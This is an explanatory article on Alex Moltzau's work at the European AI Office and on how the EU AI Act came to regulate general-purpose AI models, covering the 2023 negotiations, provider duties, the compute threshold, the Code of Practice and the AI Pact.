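# Alex Moltzau on regulating general-purpose AI and foundation models in Europe

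## Who is Alex Moltzau, and why did general-purpose AI trouble the AI Act?

Alex Moltzau is a Norwegian specialist in artificial intelligence policy. From about mid-2024 he worked in Brussels at the European AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, and he has since returned to a government post in Norway. The AI Office helps enforce the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it had particular uses of AI in mind, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models, which can do almost any task with text, did not fit this approach well, and the EU's legislators argued over them until December 2023. Moltzau arrived in Brussels after the main decision, to help put the law into practice.

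### Career and public record

Before working in AI policy, Moltzau was a marketing director, ran a design agency for two years, studied social anthropology with computer science, and worked in risk consulting at KPMG Norway, according to a LinkedIn text of his that the analytics site Taplio reproduces. He says he also wrote a new article about artificial intelligence every day for 500 days as a personal project. He gives no dates for the project, but he had finished it by the time he wrote the text, when he had only recently begun working with NORA.ai, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium. He later said he had spent five years in Norwegian AI policy, so the daily articles probably predate ChatGPT and the quarrel over foundation models.

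NORA.ai is a publicly owned consortium of 11 universities and university colleges and five research institutes. Moltzau led its coordinating work on policy and ethics, according to *Alex Moltzau*, his profile on the OECD's AI policy site. He mapped Norway's AI labs and research projects one by one, then did the same for the government's own AI projects. He also took a second master's degree, in artificial intelligence for public services, and wrote his thesis on how model cards could be used in the public sector. A model card is a short document in which a developer explains what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. The AI Act now requires similar documentation from model makers, but we can't infer Moltzau's view of the law from his thesis topic.

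Moltzau joined the AI Office on the day it went live, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*, a page from his visit to Cambridge in March 2025. Norway's digitalisation ministry lent him to the Commission as a seconded national expert, and he worked in the unit for AI regulation and compliance. The AI Office is best known for its authority over general-purpose models, but his main work there was on regulatory sandboxes, according to a biography in ADAPT's *A Dialogue on AI and Data Governance When the World is Watching* (2025), the programme of a Brussels workshop held that May. Sandboxes are supervised settings in which companies test AI products together with a regulator. He coordinated the group in which member states discuss sandboxes and co-wrote the Commission's draft rules for them. He also put together the AI Pact, in which organisations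 pledge to apply parts of the Act early.

Moltzau is now setting up KI Norge, the Norwegian government's AI unit, inside the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, according to his current profile, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex Moltzau*. He is currently focusing on national AI compute capacity, the processing power a country has available for AI. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) presented KI Norge as part of the national system for implementing and enforcing the AI Act. Norway is not an EU member, but its government is bringing the Act into Norwegian law.

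This account of Moltzau draws on institutional profiles, one set of official slides, talks, and the few signed texts found outside the publishing platform Medium. It does not draw on his Medium essays, which may include views missing here.

Two items date from before Moltzau's move to Brussels. In autumn 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, he gave an interview in English to a Norwegian data management podcast. The episode notes, MetaDAMA's *Alex Moltzau*, introduce him as one of the country's most outspoken experts on AI policy and ethics and describe a conversation about how well equipped Norway was. By April 2024 he had also sent the Norwegian government a submission on its digitalisation strategy, written in Norwegian and expressly without affiliation to any organisation or employer. *Innspill fra Alex Moltzau til Digitaliseringsstrategien* makes a single recommendation,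 that the state set up a clear national unit to coordinate AI in the public sector. He also wanted the authorities to involve citizens in discussions of how the technology affects their daily lives. The submission is the plainest personal policy argument in the record, but its one recommendation is about how the Norwegian state should organise itself and does not address the makers of AI models.

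The *Harvard Data Science Review* published an article in 2024 on why sandboxes should involve academic researchers. The move happened the same year, so the year alone doesn't show which came first.

The rest comes from his time at the Commission. European AI Office slides that carry Moltzau's name set out the Commission's account of the law and list events of early 2025 as recent. In February 2025 the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) thanked him among people who had contributed in a personal capacity, but it attributed no passage to him. In June 2025 he spoke for the AI Office at a workshop in Oslo, and the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries* (2025) includes his opening remarks. He spoke of balancing responsibility and innovation, and said that as citizens "we want great products, but also safe products and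 services". He also said that regulators need evidence of whether products work as intended, that sandboxes are a good way to get it, and that Europe does not necessarily have the best solutions. Hardly anyone on either side of the foundation model dispute would have objected to these remarks, so they are poor evidence of where he stood.

In writing under his own name, he comes closest to discussing general-purpose models in a list of six questions for his Cambridge visit. One concerns "qualified alerts", the warnings that the Act's panel of independent scientists can send to the AI Office about a model that may pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Another asks whether general-purpose models will dominate the panel's discussions in the coming years, or whether narrower AI and the high-risk cases that matter to member states will get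 more attention. He could have asked this second question out of worry that general-purpose models were getting too much attention or too little, and as an official who dealt with member states every week, he also had a practical reason to want to know.

### A law that sorts AI by its use

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by what people would use them for, and the final Act keeps those classes. The European AI Office slides give examples of each class. The Act prohibits a few practices outright, including social scoring. AI in employment or medical devices is high-risk and has to meet a list of requirements. A chatbot that could pass for a human has to disclose that it is a machine. Spam filters and AI in video games carry no obligations.

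A system's risk level depends on its intended purpose, the use for which its maker puts it on the market. This approach makes sense because the same statistical technique can filter spam or job applications, and the possible harm depends far more on the use than on the mathematics. A stated purpose also gives inspectors something to test against, as in EU safety law for toys or medical devices, and the law can leave alone the many uses of AI that threaten nobody.

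The scheme assumes that a product has one purpose, or a few. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, does not fit that assumption. *In Global Rush to Regulate AI, Europe Set to Be Trailblazer* (Techlife News, May 2023) reported that the original proposal barely mentioned general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Legislators had considered including them but were unsure how to do it, or whether they needed to. Then ChatGPT "kind of boom, exploded", said Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian member of the European Parliament who co-led work on the bill.

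The final Act creates a separate legal category for *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform many different tasks and be built into many products. In 2023 the usual term was *foundation model*, meaning a broadly trained model that others adapt. The two terms largely overlap, but the Act defines only *general-purpose AI model*.

The Act also distinguishes general-purpose AI models (Article 3(63)) from AI systems (Article 3(1)). According to European Commission guidance, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually also has some form of interface. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT is a system, and the language model that produces its answers is a model. The risk levels in the 2021 proposal covered only systems.

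### One model, two products

Two companies might pay to use the same language model. The first runs a cooking app that drafts recipes from what users type in about the contents of their fridge. The second sells employers software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Both companies send text to a model they didn't train and get text back, and the same network drafts the recipes and ranks the candidates.

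Under the 2021 proposal, the cooking app is in the lowest risk tier and the ranking software is high-risk. The model is much harder to place. If its maker offers it as a general text tool, it has no listed intended purpose, and the maker has no obligations. If every foreseeable use counts, the model is high-risk, because someone will eventually use it to screen job applicants. The maker would then have to meet the requirements for hiring software, even though the model mostly drafts recipes and e-mails. Neither result is attractive, and the concept of intended purpose offers no natural middle ground.

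Suppose the ranking software marks down applicants who have a gap in their employment, and so pushes many mothers down the list. Someone has to find the fault, correct it and answer for it. The European AI Office slides list dataset quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy among the high-risk requirements. The software company can handle several of these on its own. It can log each ranking, have a recruiter review the results, and run test applications that differ only in the employment gap, which would expose the pattern. Dataset quality is harder, because the company has never seen the text the model learned from and cannot retrain the model. It can instruct the model to ignore employment gaps and check whether that works, but it has to check again whenever the model's maker issues a new version.

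The argument for holding the product company responsible is that only it knows what the product is for. It chose to use a general text model to rank job applicants, it could have picked another model or none, and only it can test the rankings in the setting where they do harm. This approach also avoids burdening the cooking app. But the company may be a small firm that buys from a very large one, and it would be vouching for a model it cannot inspect. If fifty firms build hiring tools on the same model, each has to find the same flaw separately, and each can only patch it in its own product.

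The model's maker can correct the flaw once for everybody, and it already has the information that the fifty firms lack. But it doesn't know about most of the products built on its model, and a fault may only become visible in a particular product. Marking down career gaps, for example, is harmless when the model is used to draft recipes. A maker who was liable for every use might also forbid the risky ones in its terms of sale, which would shift liability back to the firms building on the model without making any applicant safer.

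In practice there are usually more than two parties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates four roles: the foundation model provider; the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on specialized data; the integrator, who builds it into a product; and the deployer, who uses the product. In the hiring case, the bias against career gaps could have come from a fine-tuner training the model on one employer's past decisions. It could equally have come from the original training text, from the integrator's instructions to the model, or from an employer who set the software to give weight to unbroken experience, and the applicant would see the same rejection in each case.

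The Act defines a *provider* as the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It uses the same word for the makers of AI systems, so the hiring example has two providers, one of a model and one of a high-risk system, each with its own obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that model providers need obligations because general-purpose models form the basis for a range of downstream systems, and their providers have to understand them well enough for others to integrate them. In the example, the model's maker therefore has to give the hiring company some of the information it cannot find out by itself. Splitting the duties seems better here, since each firm can do things that the other can't, but it leaves open how large the model maker's share should be and whether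 the law or the industry should set it.

That question went to the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on the text of an EU law. France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation for foundation models, but the political agreement of 8 December 2023 put binding duties on their providers. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance, and they doubt whether the rules will be enforceable and remain suitable over time. Another analysis, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, asks whether the agreement abandoned the risk-based approach of the original proposal. The agreement did at least drop the idea that risk depends on use. A model provider's duties begin before anyone knows whether the model will end up in a cooking app or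 a hiring tool, so the legislators needed another way to judge risk. For the strictest duties, they chose the model's capabilities.

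## Should foundation models have been left to self-regulation?

The European Parliament at first wanted every provider of a foundation model to have the same basic duties, regardless of the model's capability. It adopted this version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Five months later France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation instead, and the disagreement nearly derailed the negotiations.

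### From Parliament's text to the joint paper

The European Parliament's amendments set out the duties in a new Article 28b. They applied whether a company sold a model by itself, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence. Before release, the provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to examine its data sources for bias, test the model extensively, register it in an EU database, and write documentation that would let firms building on the model meet their own duties. Makers of generative AI, which produces text, images or video, also had to build in safeguards against illegal output, publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training, and follow the Act's transparency rules, which included disclosing that content was AI-generated.

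The member states, which negotiate through the Council, had agreed on a narrower position in December 2022. They wanted duties for general-purpose systems only in connection with high-risk uses, so a provider could avoid these duties by ruling out such uses in its terms, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out. France itself had chaired the Council earlier that year, when the Council first drafted such duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

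Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and sought a compromise. Its plan for the trilogue of 24 October had three tiers, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies joined. All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" models, which Spain wanted to identify by training compute, would also have to undergo red-teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with very many users.

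After that trilogue a tiered agreement looked likely, and Parliament's negotiators gave up on uniform duties. On 5 November the Spanish presidency presented a draft text, but the Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. Taylor Wessing reported that the Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that two days later Spain proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models.

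In a Council working group on 9 November, several member states, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. The next day, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that as he left the room he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday, when he spoke to the privacy professionals' association IAPP for its article *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he put the chance at 50-50.

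The three governments circulated their joint paper on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. "This is a declaration of war," a parliament official said in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

The proposal was less sweeping than this reaction suggests. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems but objected to rules for the models inside them. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that OpenAI would have had to follow the Act for ChatGPT but not for GPT-4, the model behind it.

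The mandatory element was a model card for each foundation model. Developers would give details such as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use and its limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report developers who broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. The governments also opposed dividing foundation models into two tiers.

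### Risk in the application or in the model

The three governments' main argument in the joint paper was that the risks of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology itself. The Commission had sorted AI by use in its 2021 proposal, and the governments wanted to keep that approach. People who held this view compared a general-purpose model to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop a buyer from hitting someone with it.

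The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded to the comparison in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). It argued that restrictions on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce the damage regardless of who uses it, and that few other products can give people instructions for writing malware or spreading pathogens. The three governments could have answered that a chatbot which gives out such instructions is a general-purpose system, and that they were willing to regulate those. That answer covers ChatGPT, but if someone downloads a model and runs it without any company's chatbot around it, there is no application provider to regulate.

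The critics' other reply was that product makers cannot repair some faults. The institute argued that if the training data contain biases, the model will discriminate more "irrespective of what product developers do". That goes too far, since the hiring company in the earlier example could at least work around the bias against career gaps. But the company could not remove the bias from the model, and this weaker point is enough to show that rules for applications leave a gap.

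Model cards would have filled part of the gap by listing known weaknesses for product makers. The institute objected that model cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, were already widely used and relied on developers' own assessments. Even with an honest card, the hiring company would only have learned that the model marks down career gaps, and somebody would still have had to fix the problem.

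Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, doubted that the product makers could have demanded a fix by contract, because model providers often have the stronger bargaining position. Parliament had seen the same problem in June. Another of its amendments would have released small firms and start-ups from unfair contract terms that a larger supplier had imposed on them, if the supply was for a high-risk system.

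### A code without penalties

Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron, since a rule is either mandatory or self-regulatory. *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. The Future of Life Institute cited the precedent of X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation without the Commission being able to prevent it.

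Some of this criticism overlooked that the three governments had provided for an outside check on the model cards and allowed for sanctions later. But sanctions would have required an observation period of unspecified length, then repeated breaches of the code that developers failed to correct after others reported them, and then an impact assessment. Only breaches of the transparency requirements counted, so a developer who published complete model cards but neglected security would not have brought sanctions any closer.

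The better argument for waiting was that nobody yet knew how to test these models properly. The three governments' objection to "un-tested norms" had some merit. The European AI Forum called the evaluation of foundation models an unsolved question, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* found the available benchmarks costly and open to criticism. A legislator who fixes a test too early may oblige companies to pass a bad one for years. This is a reason to leave the technical detail out of the law, but it hardly applies to documentation. Developers already knew how to write model cards, and the three governments wanted to require them. Voss, from Parliament's side, said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for.

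### The burden on European firms

Industry groups answered that binding rules would hold back a sector that was already behind. In *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), the trade association DigitalEurope and its national counterparts wrote that only 8 percent of European companies used AI. They warned lawmakers not to regulate new European developers "out of existence before they get a chance to scale", and wanted the rules for foundation models limited to transparency. They also cited Commission data that a firm of 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market under the Act. That figure applies to firms that sell AI products, not to model developers, and if developers had been required to do less, the product firms might well have had to do more.

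Small firms were divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 enterprises according to the Future of Life Institute, wanted requirements for foundation models. Firms that buy a model benefit when the supplier has to document and test it.

The companies with most to lose were the few in Europe that developed models themselves, above all Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral. Both feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors with far more money and computing power, Taylor Wessing reported. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch, Meyer wrote, and Mistral's lobbying was led by its co-founder Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. Open Future quoted Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the file, as saying that "Big Tech and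 AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest". These connections may explain why Paris and Berlin listened, though not why Italy signed, but the argument about costs could still be right.

It was a fair objection to Article 28b. Open Future, an advocacy group that firmly opposed self-regulation, accepted that independent open-source developers could not have met Parliament's June requirements. The objection was much weaker against Spain's plan, whose strictest duties would have fallen mainly on the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. The three governments replied that customers might trust the smaller European providers less if only the big American ones had to follow the rules, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. That may be so, but it is an awkward argument for a code without penalties, since it assumes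 that customers value firm rules.

Less than four weeks before the joint paper, Aleph Alpha had signed the European AI Forum's statement, which proposed considerably stricter rules than the three governments later did. The statement rejected training compute as a measure of risk but did not reject tiers as such. It proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. Closed models would also have needed outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

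Stanford CRFM considered 16 items that a provider might have to disclose and expected 13 of them to have minimal cost. The other three were the data sources, the summary of the data, and the risks with their mitigations. The researchers left out lawyers' fees and conceded that their estimates might be wrong. They could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties for high-impact models. They challenged developers who complained of high costs to name the items they meant.

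The same researchers listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and various civil-society groups among the supporters of binding rules. Searches outside the platform Medium found no dated statement by Moltzau on this dispute, so there is no basis for putting him on either side.

### The December deal

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper circulated. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", required model cards and added monitoring for models with systemic risk. It also provided for non-binding codes of practice, but did not mention sanctions. Later that week Parliament's negotiators replied in a discussion paper that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". They asked for basic transparency from all providers, and for testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards for models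 that posed systemic risks.

The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules for foundation models within the first 22 hours. They spent much of the remaining time on police use of biometric identification and reached an overall agreement shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed".

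That is true of the main question, whether the duties should be law. Providers could now face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking them. Parliament also kept the requirements to give documentation to firms that build on a model and to publish a summary of training content. But it had wanted every provider to assess and reduce risks, and the deal required this only for models with systemic risk. Parliament's Article 28b made no allowance for open-source models, while the deal exempted them unless they posed systemic risks or formed part of a high-risk system. The outcome is closer to Spain's tiers than to the text Parliament adopted in June.

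France, Germany and Italy lost on tiers and sanctions. They got their codes, but as a way for providers to show that they comply with the law, no longer as a substitute for it. The compulsory documentation includes much of what they wanted in model cards. They had also recommended European standards, and under the deal the authorities presume that a provider complies if it follows one.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds no substantial departure from the risk-based approach, because systemic risk is a further category of risk that does not belong to any single use. This is right if "risk-based" means heavier duties for greater dangers. The three governments meant the dangers of particular uses, and in that sense they lost their main argument. But the Commission had written in 2021 that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms using them,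 so the documentation duties mostly made an existing expectation binding. The codes remain optional, but if a provider whose model poses systemic risks does not follow an approved code, it must show the Commission that it complies by other means.

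## What must model providers do, and how did Moltzau present those duties?

In 2025 Moltzau explained the AI Act to Norwegian public officials on behalf of the AI Office. The Act was already in force, but its duties for model providers did not apply until that August. His slides, the European AI Office's *EU AI Act*, are on the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency's website. They cover those duties in one line and give more space to the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show they meet them.

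### The slides for Skate

The slides are undated and name the occasion only as "SKATE". Skate is a Norwegian forum of public bodies. Its members include the tax administration, the welfare agency Nav, the police directorate and the city of Oslo, according to Skate's *Møteinnkalling* (2026), a meeting notice. Skate's *Sammenhengen mellom eIDAS, SDG og IEA* says the forum also has an EU group that meets regularly to discuss EU laws Norway will adopt. Moltzau may have spoken to that group, but neither document mentions him.

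Moltzau's slides most likely date from April or May 2025. He listed two sets of Commission guidelines as recent, and the Finnish economy ministry, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö (2025), dates them to 4 and 6 February 2025. Experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July, and one slide still gives May as the end of the drafting. Another slide announces a help desk for questions about the Act, and the Commission made that help desk public in April.

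An overview slide lists the Act's four risk classes under "risk-based rules for AI systems" and covers models in a separate line, "Transparency and risk management for powerful AI models". That line is correct as a summary but combines two groups of providers, because the transparency duties apply to every general-purpose model and the risk management duties only to the most capable ones. Neither systemic risk nor a compute threshold appears in the text of the slides, though Moltzau may have talked about both.

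Moltzau may have covered these duties briefly because of his audience. Norwegian agencies mostly buy or use AI and rarely train large models, so they had more use for the slides on sandboxes and support for companies, which were also his field.

Moltzau presented the slides as a policy officer of the AI Office, and they describe the law without assessing it, so they are not evidence of his opinion. Official slides can include assessments, as when Eckhoff listed the danger of over-regulation among the possible challenges in *Norges KI-tilsyn*, a presentation about Norway's future AI supervisor. Moltzau's slides contain nothing comparable about model providers. According to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy*, he also spoke for the AI Office in a workshop discussion about innovation and regulation, but there he again explained the Act. Outside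 Medium, there is no known signed statement in which he judges the providers' duties or the systemic-risk tier.

### What every provider owes

Article 53 of the Act gives all providers of general-purpose models four duties. The first is to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the provider trained and tested it, where the data came from, and how much compute and energy the training used.

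The provider must also give companies that want to build the model into their products enough information about its capabilities and limits to meet their own obligations. The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

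The hiring company from the earlier example benefits mainly from the second duty. If the model's maker knows that the model marks down applicants with career gaps, the hiring company needs to hear about that limitation. But a maker that never looked for the pattern has nothing to pass on. Article 53 requires the maker to document its tests, but not to test for this kind of bias or correct it.

A provider of a model without systemic risk is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the model's parameters), the architecture and information on the model's use. It must still meet the copyright policy and training summary requirements. The exemption makes some sense, since anyone who has the weights can examine and retrain the model. That access would help a small hiring company less than it would help a research laboratory,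 because the company may not have the staff to do either.

### The stricter tier

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model outside the provider's controls.

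The definition of systemic risk is narrower than it sounds. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely along the value chain. Help with a serious cyberattack fits this definition well. The bias against career gaps probably does not, even if fifty hiring tools share it, because a much weaker model could have the same fault. The stricter tier would therefore probably not require the maker to fix it.

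The tiers date from the Spanish compromise of 2023. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which place it in the upper tier, when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, based on other criteria that include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. Another criterion is reach, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

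### Two models on either side of the line

Developers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments a model learns from) and then by 6. The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes a prediction, and the other four or so occur when the training procedure works out how to correct the parameters.

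Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63 percent of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. With 400 billion parameters and the same tokens, the result is different:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model exceeds the threshold by a factor of 3.6. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it at its current size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

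The estimate covers only the main training run. The Act counts cumulative compute, which under its preamble includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release. A developer whose first estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore still exceed the threshold. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 20 billion at a time, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what the 70-billion model needs.

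The same arithmetic applies to the fine-tuner in the hiring example. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of an employer's past decisions takes about 4.2 × 10^19, one fifty-thousandth of that. The fine-tuner may well have introduced the bias against career gaps, but it would still have no duties as a model provider. Any responsibility would have to come from the rules for the hiring system.

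### Compute as a measure of risk

Critics object that training compute, which measures what a developer put into a model, is a poor guide to what the model can do. The European AI Forum had rejected the measure on behalf of several companies in 2023. Better data and training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations, so a new model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. Some models also improve when they use more computing power on each answer after release, which doesn't count towards the threshold. As the best models improve, a fixed threshold also continues to cover models that are no longer among the most advanced, although the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models.

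The Commission replies that compute is only a first proxy. It can raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and add benchmarks when methods for measuring capabilities improve. The Act's preamble likewise describes compute as one of several relevant approximations.

One practical argument for the Commission's choice is that a developer knows its planned compute before training begins, while benchmark results come only afterwards, so a rule that takes effect early needs a measure like compute. The threshold misses dangerous models that fall below it, so someone has to notice them first. The scientific panel's qualified alerts exist for this purpose, and Moltzau included them in his list of questions for Cambridge.

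### The Code of Practice

Moltzau's slides cover the Code in more detail than the duties behind it. Around 1,000 organisations and individuals helped draft the Code in working groups under independent chairs, and the European AI Office monitored the process. The Code missed the May deadline given in the slides. The Commission received the final text in July, three weeks before the duties began to apply, as Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

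The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Providers that follow the safety chapter write down in advance how they will identify systemic risks and at what point a risk becomes unacceptable. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

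The website AI for Less Suffering quotes a Commission page that names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. Mistral had feared strict rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as help for companies while outside bodies develop technical standards. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but unlike a harmonised European standard, it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

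### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can demand documents, request access to a model and evaluate it, and the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Article 101 caps fines at the higher of two ceilings agreed in 2023, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

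The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act days before these powers took effect. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the two tiers and the compute threshold remain. Its preamble also contains no mention of a change to the fines for model providers.

Moltzau's slides said that the Commission might approve the Code by implementing act, which would have given it general validity across the EU. The amendment removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need formal approval.

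The slides also listed the AI Office as the supervisor of models and national authorities as the supervisors of systems. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now has exclusive authority over a system as well if the same company or group develops both the system and its model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The AI Office would therefore supervise a model maker that sold its own hiring software, while a national authority would supervise a company that bought the model and built the same software. In Norway, that authority will be the communications authority Nkom, according to Eckhoff.

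Another amendment may matter more to the hiring company. The Act already required makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the makers need. The new wording expressly includes suppliers of AI models. This gives the company a better basis than Article 53 alone for asking its supplier about career gaps, although it still has to negotiate the details with a much larger business.

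The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. In his slides, Moltzau had expected the standards in August 2025 and the rules a year later. The rules are now due to apply to hiring software from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Model providers have had binding duties since 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules will apply to a company that uses a model to rank job applicants.

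## What did Moltzau's work on the AI Pact ask of AI companies?

Companies that signed the AI Pact pledged to start applying parts of the AI Act before they had to. The pledges mostly concern high-risk systems and transparency, and the AI Office deliberately left out the duties for general-purpose models. Moltzau helped set up the scheme and gathered its signatories, who included several of the largest model developers.

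### Moltzau's part in the scheme

The Commission had started the Pact before Moltzau arrived. It invited organisations to express interest in November 2023, the same month France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper. More than 550 responded, according to Privacy World's *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact* (2024). The Commission published draft pledges only in July 2024, took comments until 21 August and planned a workshop for early September. The first companies signed the final version in Brussels on 25 September.

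According to his profile at the Centre for Science and Policy, Moltzau put the Pact together while "working directly with the Commissioner's team" and helped launch it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Aleph Alpha. His work also included gathering the signatories, according to the centre's page on his 2025 visit. It is unclear whether he drafted the pledges, so their wording is not evidence of what he thought companies should do.

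The mention of Anthropic is puzzling. *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported the day after the launch that the company had not signed, and Anthropic is not on the Commission's later list of signatories. It may have joined the Pact's network, which requires no pledge, or the profile may be wrong.

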